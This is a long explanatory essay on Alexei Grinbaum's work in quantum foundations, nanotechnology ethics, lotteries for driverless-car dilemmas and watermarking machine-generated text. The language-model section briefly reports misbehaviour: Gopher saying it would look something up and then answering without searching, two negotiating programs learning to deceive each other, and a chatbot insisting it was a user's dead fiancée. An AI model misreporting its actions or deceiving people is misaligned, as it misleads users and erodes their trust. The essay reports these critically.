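# Alexei Grinbaum: from quantum foundations to digital ethics

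## Training in physics and research on quantum theory

Alexei Grinbaum is a physicist and philosopher at CEA-Saclay, a research centre near Paris that belongs to the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). He mainly studies the foundations of quantum theory, which concern what the theory means and which principles it rests on. According to a biography from France's national ethics committee (CCNE), he also writes on the ethics of nanotechnology, synthetic biology, robotics and artificial intelligence.

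Grinbaum trained as a theoretical physicist in St Petersburg and earned a doctorate in France in 2004 with a thesis in which he tried to derive quantum theory from statements about information. Over the next decade or so he asked what counts as an observer in physics, and then whether physics needs physical objects at all. He also wrote articles on technology: one on the nanosciences in 2008, one on the responsibility of "calculating beings" in 2017, a defence of randomness in machine ethics in 2018, and one on talking to machines in 2023. His author page on Cairn.info, a French journals platform, lists him as a director of research, and he serves on several ethics committees.

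### Education and the post at LARSIM

Grinbaum's CEA staff page lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in theoretical physics from St Petersburg State University, and a diploma in cognitive science (a DEA, the French qualification that then preceded a doctorate) and a PhD from the École Polytechnique. He defended his thesis, *Le rôle de l'information dans la théorie quantique*, on 4 October 2004. His supervisor was the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who also influenced his later work on ethics. The reviewers were the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who had proposed the approach that the thesis develops, and the philosopher of physics Jeffrey Bub, who had co-written a rival derivation that the thesis criticises.

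The École Polytechnique registered Grinbaum's doctorate under economics and social sciences, with a speciality in theoretical cognitive science. Grinbaum places the work in the foundations of physics, and only its closing chapter covers cognitive science and decision theory. He wrote it at CREA, the school's centre for research in applied epistemology.

Grinbaum joined LARSIM, the philosophy of science group at CEA-Saclay, some time between 2007 and 2010. The philosopher of science Étienne Klein founded the group in 2007, according to Normandie pour la Paix's *Etienne Klein*, and by 2010 Grinbaum was listing it as his affiliation on papers. His link with the CEA may be older. The Perimeter Institute in Canada lists his affiliation as "CEA Saclay" for a February 2005 talk, *Information-theoretic approach to quantum theory*, although a preprint from the same year gives an address in Nancy.

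The group's initials stand for Laboratoire de Recherche sur les Sciences de la Matière. Université Paris-Saclay's page of the same name lists the group's publications, which cover subjects such as Einstein's cosmological constant, the nature of time, the philosophy of computational complexity, and what makes a life meaningful, although the name suggests a materials laboratory.

### Deriving quantum theory from information

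Students of quantum theory first learn its mathematics, in which the state of a system is a vector in a Hilbert space (an abstract space with lengths and angles, whose vectors can be added together), the Born rule turns these vectors into probabilities, and states change smoothly and reversibly over time. Physicists disagree about why nature should follow these rules and have proposed many rival interpretations. The thesis takes a different approach, which philosophers of physics call reconstruction, and derives the mathematics from a few plain statements.

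Lorentz and Poincaré had written down the equations of special relativity before 1905, but physicists argued over what they meant until Einstein derived them from simple principles. Rovelli wanted to derive quantum mechanics in the same way, and Grinbaum writes that Rovelli's name belongs on almost every page of the thesis. The idea that a quantum state is relative to an observer comes from Rovelli. Suppose an observer O measures a system that can take the values 1 and 2, and finds 1. A second observer, who has not yet interacted with either, must describe O and the system together as a superposition, a combination of "the value is 1 and O has read 1" with "the value is 2 and O has read 2". Both descriptions are correct by the rules of the theory, so the state depends on the observer.

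Three notions stay undefined in the derivation: system, information and fact. A fact is an act that brings information about, which in a laboratory means a measurement result. On these notions Grinbaum builds two axioms, both Rovelli's in substance:

- Axiom I: an observer can extract only a limited amount of relevant information from a system.
- Axiom II: an observer can always obtain new information about the system.

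The two statements seem to contradict each other, but the word "relevant" makes them consistent. For example, a physicist who measures an electron's spin along a vertical axis gets one of two answers, up or down. Measuring it along a horizontal axis then gives a new answer, but the old one no longer predicts the result of another vertical measurement. The physicist has gained new information but still has only one bit of relevant information.

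Grinbaum then translates the axioms into mathematics. The elementary measurement is a yes-no question, and under Axioms IV and V any two questions can be combined with "or" or "and" to form a third. A set with this structure is a lattice. Axiom VI extends the combinations to infinite sets of questions. In everyday logic, such combinations obey the distributive law, under which "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". Quantum questions violate that law but satisfy a weaker one called orthomodularity. Rovelli had asserted that the questions form an orthomodular lattice, in a sketch for which he claimed no rigour, and Grinbaum proves that they do.

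The proof is by contradiction and relies on the limit in Axiom I. If the lattice were not orthomodular, it would contain two different questions, Q1 and Q2, such that a yes to Q1 implies a yes to Q2, but asking Q2 after Q1 makes no information irrelevant. A sequence of questions starting with Q1 can extract the maximum of N bits. Inserting Q2 after Q1 would keep all of that information relevant and raise the total above N. Axiom I excludes this, so Q1 and Q2 must be the same question.

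To get from a lattice to a Hilbert space, Grinbaum introduces a Banach space, a vector space with lengths but not yet angles, and requires its closed subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts) to match the questions one for one. Axiom VII then restricts the numbers in this space to the real numbers, the complex numbers or the quaternions, a four-part extension of the complex numbers, and adds a continuity condition. Under these assumptions he proves the thesis's central theorem, that the space has an inner product, which defines angles, and is therefore a Hilbert space.

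Much of the derivation depends on the matching step. Three different lines through the origin of a plane are enough to break the distributive law, so the theory is non-classical once the questions correspond to all the closed subspaces of a space with two or more dimensions. This happens before Axiom II is used for the purpose Grinbaum gives it. Axiom I raises a similar problem. The thesis quotes a theorem of Kakutani and Mackey under which an infinite-dimensional real or complex Banach space is a Hilbert space if its closed subspaces have a suitable operation of negation, and the theorem does not mention a limit on information. The two axioms describe quantum theory well, but it is less clear that quantum theory follows from them.

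To derive the Born rule, Grinbaum adds Axiom III, which states that a fact brings information about the system and none about how the measurement took place. He takes this to mean that the probability of a yes to one question must not depend on which other questions accompany it. In any Hilbert space of more than two dimensions, Gleason's theorem then fixes the form of the probabilities as p = Tr(ρP), where P stands for the question, ρ for the state, and Tr for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The theorem does not cover a single qubit, the unit of quantum computing, because its Hilbert space has only two dimensions. The theorem also assumes that there are probabilities to assign, and Grinbaum lists their origin among his open questions.

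Grinbaum also introduces change over time by assumption. He supposes that the questions available at one moment correspond exactly to those available at any other, and that this correspondence preserves the relations between questions and varies continuously. Theorems by Wigner and Stone then yield the standard law of evolution, U(t) = exp(−itH), where H represents the energy of the system.

### Whether the measurement problem dissolves

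Every observer in the thesis has two roles. As a "P-observer" it is a physical system that interacts with other systems. As an "I-observer" it holds information and lies outside the physical description. A person, a computer or an atom can play both roles, though never both within one description. If the P-observer interacts with a system and the I-observer then puts a yes-no question to the P-observer, one can eliminate the P-observer from the mathematics, which leaves the general kind of measurement that quantum computing requires.

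The split also supports the boldest philosophical claim in the thesis, that Grinbaum's approach "dissolves" the measurement problem rather than solving it. An isolated quantum system evolves smoothly, and a measuring device that obeys the same law ends up in a superposition of different readings. Physicists always see just one reading, and the measurement problem is to explain how it arises from the superposition.

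The argument starts from the physicist John Wheeler's idea that our descriptions of the world form a loop. Physics can be based on information, as in this derivation, and a theory of how brains and computers store information can be based on physics. No theory can do both at once, because each has to cut the loop somewhere and take what lies on the other side of the cut for granted. Asking how a device produces a single result treats the holder of information as a physical thing. Grinbaum argues that this question belongs in a theory that takes physics for granted, and that raising it in one that takes information for granted is a logical error.

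The axioms count against this, because they include facts among their three undefined notions, and a fact is a definite answer to a question. The derivation therefore assumes definite answers, which are what physics would have to explain to solve the measurement problem. Only readers who accept the loop have been given a reason not to expect that explanation from inside the theory.

The difficulty is even clearer in the thesis's account of measurement, where the P-observer and the system evolve together smoothly until the I-observer asks a question and gets a yes or no answer. The jump from many possibilities to one happens at that point, and the formalism does not describe it.

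Agreement between observers also remains unexplained. If O has found the value 1, a second observer who later checks should also find 1, and should find that O's record matches the system. Rovelli hoped to guarantee this with a third axiom, that different observers' information is consistent. Grinbaum reports that he does not know how to carry out that programme, and replaces the axiom with the rule against information about the measurement. He obtains the Born rule this way, but does not explain why O and the second observer should agree on the facts.

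In the 2005 preprint *On the notion of reconstruction of quantum theory*, Grinbaum takes a milder position than in his thesis, which had called quantum theory "a pure epistemology", a theory of knowledge that excludes every assumption about real objects. The preprint allows a reader to adopt the same axioms and still believe in a reality behind them. Reconstruction now has three parts (physical principles, their translation into mathematics, and the derivation), and its advantage over interpretation is that people can disagree only about the principles. The physicist Lucien Hardy had derived quantum theory from five axioms, and Grinbaum doubts that the fifth, which requires a continuous, reversible path between any two pure states, has a physical meaning. He also concedes that his own extra assumptions "cast a shadow on the conceptual clarity of the reconstruction".

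He returned to the subject in "Reconstruction of Quantum Theory", published in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 2007, according to Philosophie.ch's *Alexei Grinbaum*. *Defending the Quantum Reconstruction Program* (2024) cites that article and a companion piece in *Philosophy of Science*.

### The observer as an algorithm

The thesis left the I-observer without any description. Grinbaum tries to provide one in *Quantum observer and Kolmogorov complexity*, which he first circulated in 2010. Rovelli had held that any physical system can observe any other. The physicist Asher Peres had objected that the two electrons in a helium atom are correlated, yet nobody would say that they measure each other. For Grinbaum, an observer differs from a merely correlated system because it can keep track of another system. It can determine which features of the world belong to that system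 and continue to treat it as the same one while its state changes. He therefore defines an observer as an algorithm that identifies systems.

Grinbaum uses Kolmogorov complexity to draw the border between quantum and classical. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an algorithm is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, and up to a constant it does not depend on the hardware. A system S is quantum for an observer X if K(S) < K(X), so that X can follow all of S's degrees of freedom (the independent quantities that fix its state). Otherwise X cannot follow all of them, and S is classical for X. He supposes that human beings have roughly equal complexity, and this may be why nobody sees another person, or a cat, as a quantum object. Nobody can calculate where the border lies, because no general procedure computes K.

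If the border shifts with the observer, observers may disagree about which systems exist. To address this, Grinbaum strings together the descriptions that many observers give of the same system and requires that the complexity of the whole, divided by the number of observers, shrink towards zero. He concludes that the complexity can grow no faster than a logarithm, and that a system is therefore real only for a class of fairly similar observers. His condition does exclude growth in proportion to the number of observers, but it allows growth faster than a logarithm, such as growth with the square root of that number.

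Grinbaum also proposes an experiment suggested by the physicist Anton Zeilinger. It would put a single fullerene, a cage of sixty carbon atoms, inside a sensitive calorimeter and fire photons at it. Each absorbed photon counts as a measurement, which the molecule stores as vibration. When its memory is full, it has to erase information, and by Landauer's principle erasure gives off heat. Laser experiments had shown that a fullerene can absorb up to ten photons at a wavelength of 308 nanometres before it breaks apart, so the calorimeter should register a sudden rise in heat after about the tenth.

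Nobody had run this test when Grinbaum proposed it, and he lists it as an open problem. Even a clear result would settle little, because he says he predicts no new physics, only a new level of explanation for heat that the molecule would release anyway. The figure of ten also comes from the laser data, not from a calculation of complexity, so a sceptic could accept the calorimeter reading and still deny that the molecule had observed anything.

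### Physics without systems

The complexity paper describes an observer without a system to observe as "a meaningless nametag". Five years later, Grinbaum argued that physics might do without systems altogether. *How device-independent approaches change the meaning of physical theory* (2015) starts from cryptography. Someone who buys a quantum encryption device may not trust the maker, and an adversary may have tampered with the source of particles. Dominic Mayers and Andrew Yao therefore devised tests that use only the apparatus's inputs and outputs. Each party chooses a setting, x or y, and records a result, a or b. The theory consists of the probabilities P(a, b | x, y) and any constraints the physicist puts on them, most often that no party's choice may affect another's statistics.

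Such a description can reach beyond quantum theory. In a Popescu–Rohrlich box, a hypothetical device, two parties each choose a setting and get a result, all with values of 0 or 1. The sum of the results always equals the product of the settings, modulo 2. Without communicating, parties with classical resources can meet this condition at most 75 per cent of the time on average, and parties who share quantum particles at most about 85 per cent. The box meets it every time without sending any signal faster than light. Its behaviour is well defined, although nobody knows how to build one and no known kind of particle could make it work.

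Grinbaum's main example is research on processes without a fixed causal order, in which no global fact determines whether Alice acted before Bob. Physicists in this field often say that a system enters a laboratory from the environment, undergoes an operation and leaves. He finds this picture unworkable because the "environment" lies outside space and time, so nothing in it could keep a system intact between laboratories. In some cases, the system would also have to enter the same laboratory twice in a single run. With three or more parties, even classical probability allows correlations that fit no causal order.

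He compares the change with Einstein's distinction between constructive theories, which build phenomena from material parts, and principle theories such as relativity, which start from general rules. Both kinds assume that there are systems to describe. Device-independent models drop this assumption, and Grinbaum proposes that physics is then about languages. The inputs and outputs are strings of symbols from finite alphabets, and the constraints determine which strings may occur. He presents this as a move away from the information-based reconstructions, and so from his own thesis, where "system" was one of the three basic notions.

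The examples show that physicists can state and study a theory without naming any system, but they don't settle whether the world contains systems. A cryptographer ignores the inside of a device because an adversary may have built it. That is little reason to think the device is empty, and the people who build such devices choose their photons and detectors carefully. Grinbaum's case is strongest for processes without causal order, where the ordinary picture of a travelling object itself breaks down.

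Grinbaum published a book, *Mécanique des étreintes* (roughly, "the mechanics of embraces"), in 2014, between these two papers. He continued to publish on physics after taking up ethics, with articles on the effectiveness of mathematics in 2019 and on effective field theories in 2020. In 2017 he published an essay in *Ethics and Information Technology* on the stories people tell about quantum theory in an age of quantum technologies.

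## The move into technology ethics and the case for chance in machine decisions

Grinbaum has been interested in the ethics of new technologies since 2003, the year before he defended his doctoral thesis. That date appears in MIAI Grenoble Alpes' *Conférence « Les robots et le mal » d'Alexei Grinbaum*, the notice for a talk he gave at the French AI institute, and in a biographical note from the research laboratory Sony CSL. His early work in this area, written with his thesis supervisor Jean-Pierre Dupuy, dealt with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. By 2017 he had turned to machines that learn from data and was arguing that they should settle some moral conflicts by drawing lots.

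### Nanotechnology and the limits of precaution

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) argue that what is new in nanotechnology is the ambition behind it, since chemists have manipulated atoms for two centuries. They trace that ambition to a 1948 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann, who conjectured that above a certain level of complexity it is easier to build a thing than to describe everything it can do. An engineer who builds such things succeeds when the result is a surprise. Dupuy and Grinbaum write that people will then lose control of their creations by design, "neither by error nor by terror". They admit that most nanotechnology of the time consisted of new materials, whose main danger was toxicity.

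They take a dilemma from the philosopher Hans Jonas. The possible consequences are so grave that people have a duty to foresee them, but the processes are so complex that nobody can. People normally have no duty to do the impossible, but here they seem to have one.

The usual answer is the precautionary principle. In the version France adopted in the Barnier law of 1995, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures against grave and irreversible damage, provided the cost is acceptable. Dupuy and Grinbaum object that nobody can make a measure proportionate to damage of unknown size. The principle also assumes that people know what they don't know, and that more research will fill the gap. But research sometimes uncovers complications that leave a decision-maker less certain. Cost-benefit analysis works while a system is far from a tipping point, when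 there is little to worry about, but fails as the tipping point gets close.

Dupuy and Grinbaum find a further source of uncertainty in the position of the observer, which Grinbaum was also studying in physics at the time. Society develops technology and tries to predict where it will lead, so it is part of the system it observes. Breuer proved that an observer inside a system can never have full information about that system's state. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that society cannot predict its own future with certainty. They do not show in detail how a theorem about observers applies to a whole society, and their conclusion rules out only certain predictions, which few forecasters claim to make.

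Their more useful point is that a public forecast changes what it describes. Suppose a bulletin announces that x per cent of drivers will take a certain motorway, and this puts some of them off, so that the actual share is 60 − x/2 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent would then lead to a share of only 30 per cent, while a forecast of 40 per cent would come true. A forecaster who knows that people are listening has to look for this fixed point, where the forecast matches the result it produces. Dupuy and Grinbaum call this way of thinking "projected time" and contrast it with the familiar decision tree, in which the past is fixed and the future branches.

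They propose a method called "ongoing normative assessment", in which scientists and the public keep producing images of the future that are attractive enough to want and credible enough to act on. The method also uses images of catastrophe that are repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent it. Credibility matters because, in their view, people can know that a disaster is coming and still not believe it.

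The reverse version also has a problem, because a warning that prevents a disaster turns out to be false and so cannot be a fixed point. Dupuy and Grinbaum reply that the catastrophe must stay in the future with a vanishingly small weight, which they say is not a probability. They cite London's police commissioner, John Stevens, who said in 2004 that an attack was inevitable and that his job was to make sure it did not happen. His remark makes sense as an attitude, but Dupuy and Grinbaum give no way to measure the weight, so their method offers little help to a government that has to choose which disaster to prepare for.

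The word "normative" in the method's name refers to moral luck, the idea that blame can depend on things outside a person's control. A gambler who draws from an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black should bet on black, and that bet is right even if a white ball comes out. But people judge a drunk driver who skids across a crossing and kills a child far more harshly than one who drives the same way when the crossing is empty. Dupuy and Grinbaum think societies are in the driver's position when they develop a powerful technology, because the verdict on their choice will depend on what happens later. Grinbaum used the idea again in his work on driverless cars and in a 2020 article on the moral luck of scientists.

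The article reached some readers outside philosophy. In *Nanotechnology advice from philosopher & physicist surprisingly useful*, a blogger for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, found the article's advice worthwhile but admitted to not having read all of its roughly 10,000 words.

### Two European projects

Grinbaum also worked on European projects with more practical aims. He was the French coordinator of observatoryNano, an EU-funded observatory of nanotechnology, and a partner in RRI-Practice (RRI stands for "responsible research and innovation").

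According to *Methods to better link nanotechnology developments with socioeconomic impacts*, a summary from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, observatoryNano covered ten sectors, including food, energy, medicine, security and textiles. Its partners reported on the ethical and social effects of nanotechnology in each sector and gave policymakers annual factsheets and briefings. They also interviewed opinion leaders about individual and collective responsibility, and built an online tool for businesses to check the safety and social effects of their products.

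They wrote an ethics toolkit for scientists. *Euro-Asian exploration on nanoethics toolkit*, The Broker's account of its presentation in Seoul in August 2010, describes the toolkit as having the modest aim of helping readers form their own view of the debate. Nanowerk (2012) announced a report that included results from testing the toolkit as an aid for scientists who talk to the public about their research. CORDIS credits the partners as a group, so it is hard to tell how much of the toolkit was Grinbaum's.

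### The learning machine as an informer

The toolkit left conclusions to its readers, but Grinbaum took a firm position of his own in June 2017, in a Paris lecture titled *Délivrer l'ordinateur du mal* (roughly, "delivering the computer from evil"). He developed it in a 2018 article and then in a short book, *Les robots et le mal* ("robots and evil", 2019). One of the book's cases is the death of a woman hit by an autonomous Uber vehicle in Arizona on 18 March 2018. Grinbaum asks how to stop artificial intelligence from replacing people as moral agents, the beings who bear responsibility for what they do, rather than how to make it benevolent.

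His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learning machine that takes part in a human conflict acts as an informer, because people turn the correlations it finds into accusations.
2. The machine has words for good and evil but no knowledge of either.
3. It should therefore not stand in for a human being as a moral agent.
4. Drawing lots is neither good nor evil, so a machine that draws lots in a moral conflict stays out of that role.

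Grinbaum's first step draws on imperial Rome, where a *delator* was someone who denounced others to the authorities. In Philostratus's life of the holy man Apollonius of Tyana, Apollonius meets other prisoners in a Roman jail. One, from Cilicia, inherited a fortune late in life. He has done nothing, but his money would help him if he ever decided to plot against the emperor. Another planted fruit trees and vines on a small island at the mouth of a river, and the informers reasoned that people who hide on islands usually have something to hide. Such reasoning may hold for rich men or islanders in general, but it is not evidence against either prisoner.

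Grinbaum argues that a learning machine works in the same way. It finds statistical patterns in a mass of data and applies them to a single case without identifying a cause. The person reading the result supplies the cause and mistakes a correlation for a hidden truth about someone.

This is a good description of software that scores people as likely offenders or bad debtors. It fits a driverless car less well, since driving involves no accusation. Grinbaum treats the two together because each involves a machine in a human conflict, but chance is not an equally good remedy for both. Adding chance to a system that scores suspects might spread the false accusations more evenly, but it would not reduce their number.

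The second step rests on how such machines learn. The chatbots Grinbaum discussed in 2017 imitate human conversations, and translation programs imitate human translations. Both can repeat falsehoods as easily as truths because they have no test of truth of their own. Grinbaum compares this to the devil in John's Gospel, whom Jesus calls a liar with no truth in him. He draws on the anthropologist René Girard, who read the passage as an account of imitation that leads to violence. In the Hebrew Bible, "ha-satan" was a title meaning "the accuser" before it became a name. At one stage the book was going to be called *Satanas Ex Machina*.

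Even writers who draw on the same religious tradition can disagree about whether a machine could learn ethics from texts. *From the Tree of Knowledge* (2020), which applies Jewish ethics to driverless cars, suggests training machines on core religious writings, much as people learn from them, while leaving the ultimate moral responsibility with humans. Grinbaum would say that this gives the machine more words. He does not explain what knowledge of good and evil would add to the words, or how anyone could tell that a machine had it. The third step can hold without an answer, because a society may decide to keep responsibility with people whatever its machines know.

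### Achan and the drawing of lots

Grinbaum supports the last step with a biblical story, and he opens the lecture by explaining why a myth should matter to computer science. A listener who knows a melody on the piano will recognise it on the violin, although the instruments sound different. Grinbaum similarly looks for a relation between roles that appears in both a myth and a technology, setting aside the characters and the hardware. He warns against treating the myth and the technology as the same thing or claiming that they share an origin.

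The story comes from chapter 7 of the Book of Joshua. The Israelites have taken Jericho, where God has forbidden them, on pain of death, to keep any of the inhabitants' property. They then lose a battle at the small town of Ai. God tells Joshua that someone has broken the ban and the culprit must burn. In the Talmud's version, Joshua asks for the name, and God answers, "But am I a *delator*?" and tells him to cast lots.

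The lot falls on a man called Achan, who protests that it could just as well have fallen on Joshua. Joshua asks him to confess, because the tribes will also divide the promised land by lot. Achan confesses at once. Grinbaum takes this to mean that Achan has understood that trust in the procedure is at stake, not his own life. God avoids accusing anyone by leaving the choice to chance, and Grinbaum wants designers to put learning machines in the same position.

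The relation between the roles carries over, but much of what makes the lottery acceptable in the story is missing. Achan is guilty, and his confession confirms that the lot picked the right man. A pedestrian in front of a car has done nothing wrong, so there is no confession to confirm the choice. The Israelites also trusted the God who ordered the draw. Grinbaum acknowledges that people may not trust a machine in this way, and one chapter of his book is about how to keep their trust. The comparison helps explain why someone might prefer a lottery to an informer, but it is unlikely to persuade a reader who doubts that a car should draw lots.

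He makes a more direct case in Orange's *Randomness*, a conversation with Frédéric Serval, who managed a data analysis department at LEGO. They discuss the trolley problem, in which every action kills someone. One proposal is to let the public vote on who should die, and another is to have the machine optimise a quantity, such as the number of survivors. Grinbaum answers that moral judgement also depends on consequences that nobody can yet know, as in the drunk driver example, and that people do not hold their values in a fixed numerical order. A programmer who writes such an order into a machine is claiming a precision that people do not have. Grinbaum himself does not know whether justice matters more than freedom, and decides according to context and instinct.

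### What a lottery would cost

Suppose a driverless car cannot stop and must kill either one person or a group of three. A car that always spares the three kills one person. A car that tosses a fair coin kills one person half the time and three the other half, an average of (1 + 3)/2 = 2 deaths. A compromise is a lottery weighted by group size, which gives the group of three a ¾ chance of being spared. The average is then ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5 deaths.

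| Rule | Single person's chance of survival | Chance of survival for each of the three | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always spare the three | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Even lottery | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Lottery weighted by numbers | 25% | 75% | 1.5 |

The gap widens with group size. When one person is set against n, the even lottery leads to (n + 1)/2 deaths on average, which grows without limit, while the weighted one leads to 2n/(n + 1), which stays below two. The lecture does not specify the odds. Weighting them would limit the average number of deaths, but the car would have to count people and treat the number as morally important, and Grinbaum wants to keep such judgements out of the machine.

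His reply to the extra deaths is that chance was never meant to reduce harm. He told Serval that its purpose is to remove the machine from "the field of ethical judgement". The even lottery does give all four people the same chance of survival, whereas the fixed rule gives one of them none. That counts in the lottery's favour, but less so if people consider the rule before they know which of the four they will be. Someone equally likely to be any of them has a 75 per cent chance of surviving under the fixed rule, 62.5 per cent under the weighted lottery and 50 per cent under the even one, so all four would have reason to choose the fixed rule in advance.

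A manufacturer also writes one program for a whole fleet. Over a thousand such crashes, the even lottery would kill about a thousand more people than the fixed rule. In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma gives a related example of a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or gamble on a second accident. She argues that wherever there is risk, judging such choices in aggregate rather than singly can change the verdict. In her talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, Thoma adds that people would use artificial agents only if they decided roughly as well as humans, and that self-driving cars are partly meant to be safer. That aim is hard to reconcile with a rule that knowingly adds deaths.

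How much this matters depends on how often such choices arise. Grinbaum calls the trolley problem a model, and notes that a real car has little time and incomplete data. Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) treats the problem as a poor guide to the ethics of automated driving, and prefers to ask how a vehicle should manage the risk of a crash under uncertainty. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), which cites a 2018 article by Grinbaum, describes trolley cases for cars as perhaps the most common "(mis-)use" of a philosophical thought experiment in AI. If these criticisms are right, few people would die because of a lottery, but a lottery would also leave most ethical questions about automated driving unanswered. For example, a car that overtakes a cyclist has to decide how much room to leave, and nobody would want it to decide by chance.

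### Who makes the choice, and who can question it

Randomising is itself a choice that someone has to make. Serval made a similar point about optimisation, whose goals always come from people. Before a car can draw lots, its designers must decide what counts as a dilemma, which options go into the draw and with what odds. Grinbaum can accept this because he wants responsibility to stay with humans, and the lottery is meant to keep it from passing to the machine.

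It is less clear that the lottery is needed for that. France's national pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN), to which Grinbaum belonged, reached the same view of the machine with a shorter argument. Its *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021) holds that a car is not a moral agent because it follows algorithms its designer has defined. People may still see it as one, particularly when they talk about a car's "decision to kill", so the committee recommends that regulations replace "autonomous vehicle" with "vehicle with automated driving".

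Random choice is one of five possibilities in that opinion, and the committee recommends none of them over the others. The justification given for it is close to Grinbaum's, that it breaks the causal chains that lead to harm and keeps people from making moral projections onto the vehicle. The other four possibilities are to keep such vehicles out of certain areas, give them separate lanes, write explicit rules into law, or have the software treat a dilemma like any other situation. A legal rule would leave responsibility with people, just as a lottery would.

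The German ethics commission whose report the CNPEN summarises went further towards explicit rules. It asked that software not distinguish between people and not sacrifice anyone uninvolved in the use of the vehicles. A lottery with equal odds meets the first condition, but it could break the second by sending the car into a bystander. The case for chance therefore depends on whether people would stop blaming a machine once they knew that it had drawn lots. Grinbaum illustrates this with the story of Achan but offers no experiment to support it.

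The remaining difficulty is explanation. Cairn.info lists Grinbaum's 2018 article under the English title "Against transparency", and he has called opacity an essential value in machine ethics. Many people who worry about automated decisions want transparency. *Just Randomness?*, a Real Life essay that discusses the "random" selection of airport passengers for extra searches, argues that making algorithms harder to explain does not make them fairer. The CNPEN wants regulations to require transparency of design, in a form suited to users and to the authorities that certify vehicles.

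The best reply is that everything about a lottery can be made public except why it produced a particular result. A manufacturer could publish the odds and let inspectors test the generator, and a victim's family could then learn exactly how the car had chosen. That is more than anyone can learn from many neural networks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) recommends giving people a way to challenge the results of systems that nobody fully understands, and this kind of openness would partly allow that.

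Grinbaum makes this reply harder to use, because he does not insist on a real lottery. The computer scientist Serge Abiteboul told him that the idea needs irreducible randomness, for example from a quantum device. Grinbaum, who had spent years on the foundations of quantum theory, disagrees and holds that users need only think the choice is random. An inspector who examined such a system might find an ordinary rule behind the apparent chance. Serval asked whether this made the arrangement a matter of faith. Grinbaum preferred the word "trust", and conceded that trust would be hard to win. He said people had found random draws unacceptable and even unfair when the French platforms that assign students to university places used them, although he thought attitudes were slowly changing.

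## Views on machines that produce language

In *Les robots et le mal*, Grinbaum claimed that a learning machine has words for good and evil but no knowledge of either. Three years later, he and Laurynas Adomaitis, who also worked at LARSIM, made a broader claim about language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. In *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language* (2022), they argue that such programs mean nothing by any of their words, and that any sufficiently long text they produce should carry a watermark, a detectable mark showing that it came from a machine. As in his case for letting machines draw lots, Grinbaum wants to stop people from mistaking a machine for a person.

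### From empty words to a duty to mark them

Grinbaum and Adomaitis call language models "asemantic", meaning that they process strings of symbols without understanding the words. Unlike a person, a model cannot be responsible for what it writes, so readers have less reason to trust a newspaper article by a machine than one by a journalist.

Users still tend to imagine someone behind the words. The chatbot ELIZA had this effect in 1966, and in 2022 a Google engineer said that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also describe a user who asked Gopher, another language model, about the history of Prague Castle. Gopher replied that it wasn't sure it had learned this and offered to look it up, which was only a likely thing for a person to say at that point. When the user accepted, Gopher produced an answer without searching for anything.

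This kind of projection can occur even when the user is not fooled. A man named Joshua used a chatbot based on GPT-3 to imitate his dead fiancée, Jessica. When he asked whether it was really her, the program replied that of course it was, and he answered that she had died. He knew he was talking to a program, but the conversations still affected him strongly. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest that an emotional response arises so fast that it briefly suspends the user's knowledge.

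They also list harms other than distress. Someone might take a chatbot's suggestion of suicide as advice. Two programs learning to negotiate learned to deceive each other, although nobody had designed them to. Language models can also produce political disinformation in bulk, and a regulator who wants to limit it must be able to distinguish it from what citizens write.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis add a medieval legend in which the prophet Jeremiah builds a golem, an artificial man, so perfect that it can speak. The golem warns him that people who meet in the street will no longer know which of them God made and which Jeremiah made. When he asks what to do, it answers, "Undo me." They fear that similar confusion about language models could lead people to abandon the technology, so they think a mark would also protect its future.

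The conclusion does not follow from the projection premise. If people project feelings onto a program they know to be a program, telling them what it is will not stop them. A watermark would not have helped Joshua, especially one he could not see. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that marking will not by itself prevent emotional manipulation or fake news, but they call it a necessary step. Their case for marking is much stronger when the reader does not know where a text came from, as with a newspaper article, a political message or a student's essay.

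### A code of letters at equal distances

The mark they propose comes from a supposed discovery that turned out to be false. In 1994 Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg reported a code in the Hebrew text of Genesis. They read letters at equal intervals and believed they had found the names and dates of birth and death of famous rabbis who lived centuries after the text was written. In 1999 McKay and colleagues showed that the same methods gave equally "significant" results in *War and Peace*.

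Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest planting such a code on purpose. A text from GPT-3 could repeat the letters G, P, T with 256 letters from each to the next, or have an "o" at every 64th character. A shorter distance makes the method easier to see. In the sentence "Your large veggie pizza has two toppings", every eighth letter, ignoring spaces, spells GPT:

| Word | Letters | Marked letter |
|---|---|---|
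| Your | 1–4 | |
| large | 5–9 | G (8) |
| veggie | 10–15 | |
| pizza | 16–20 | P (16) |
| has | 21–23 | |
| two | 24–26 | T (24) |
| toppings | 27–34 | |

The customer gets an ordinary sentence about a pizza. But if an editor changes "veggie" to "vegetarian", which is four letters longer, the P moves to place 20 and the T to place 28, which destroys the code. In a long text, an edit breaks only the copy it falls in, since the later copies all move together. But at a distance of 256, one copy of GPT stretches over about 110 English words, so an editor who lengthened or shortened the text once every hundred words would destroy nearly every copy. Grinbaum and Adomaitis reject watermarks based on spelling variants because copy editors tend to change the spellings, but their own code is at least as fragile.

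They also say that no such code exists in human texts, which is true only of long codes. In English, about 2 per cent of letters are G, 2 per cent P and 9 per cent T, so the chance of finding GPT from any given starting point is roughly 1 in 29,000. A text of 10,000 letters has about 9,500 starting points, and more than a quarter of such texts would contain the sequence by accident. The "Bible code" arose from accidents of this kind. Two copies in a row would appear by chance in only about one such text in 100,000, so a repeated sequence is better evidence of a deliberate code. Detecting the repetition requires at least 1,281 letters, or about 270 words, without an edit that shifts the spacing.

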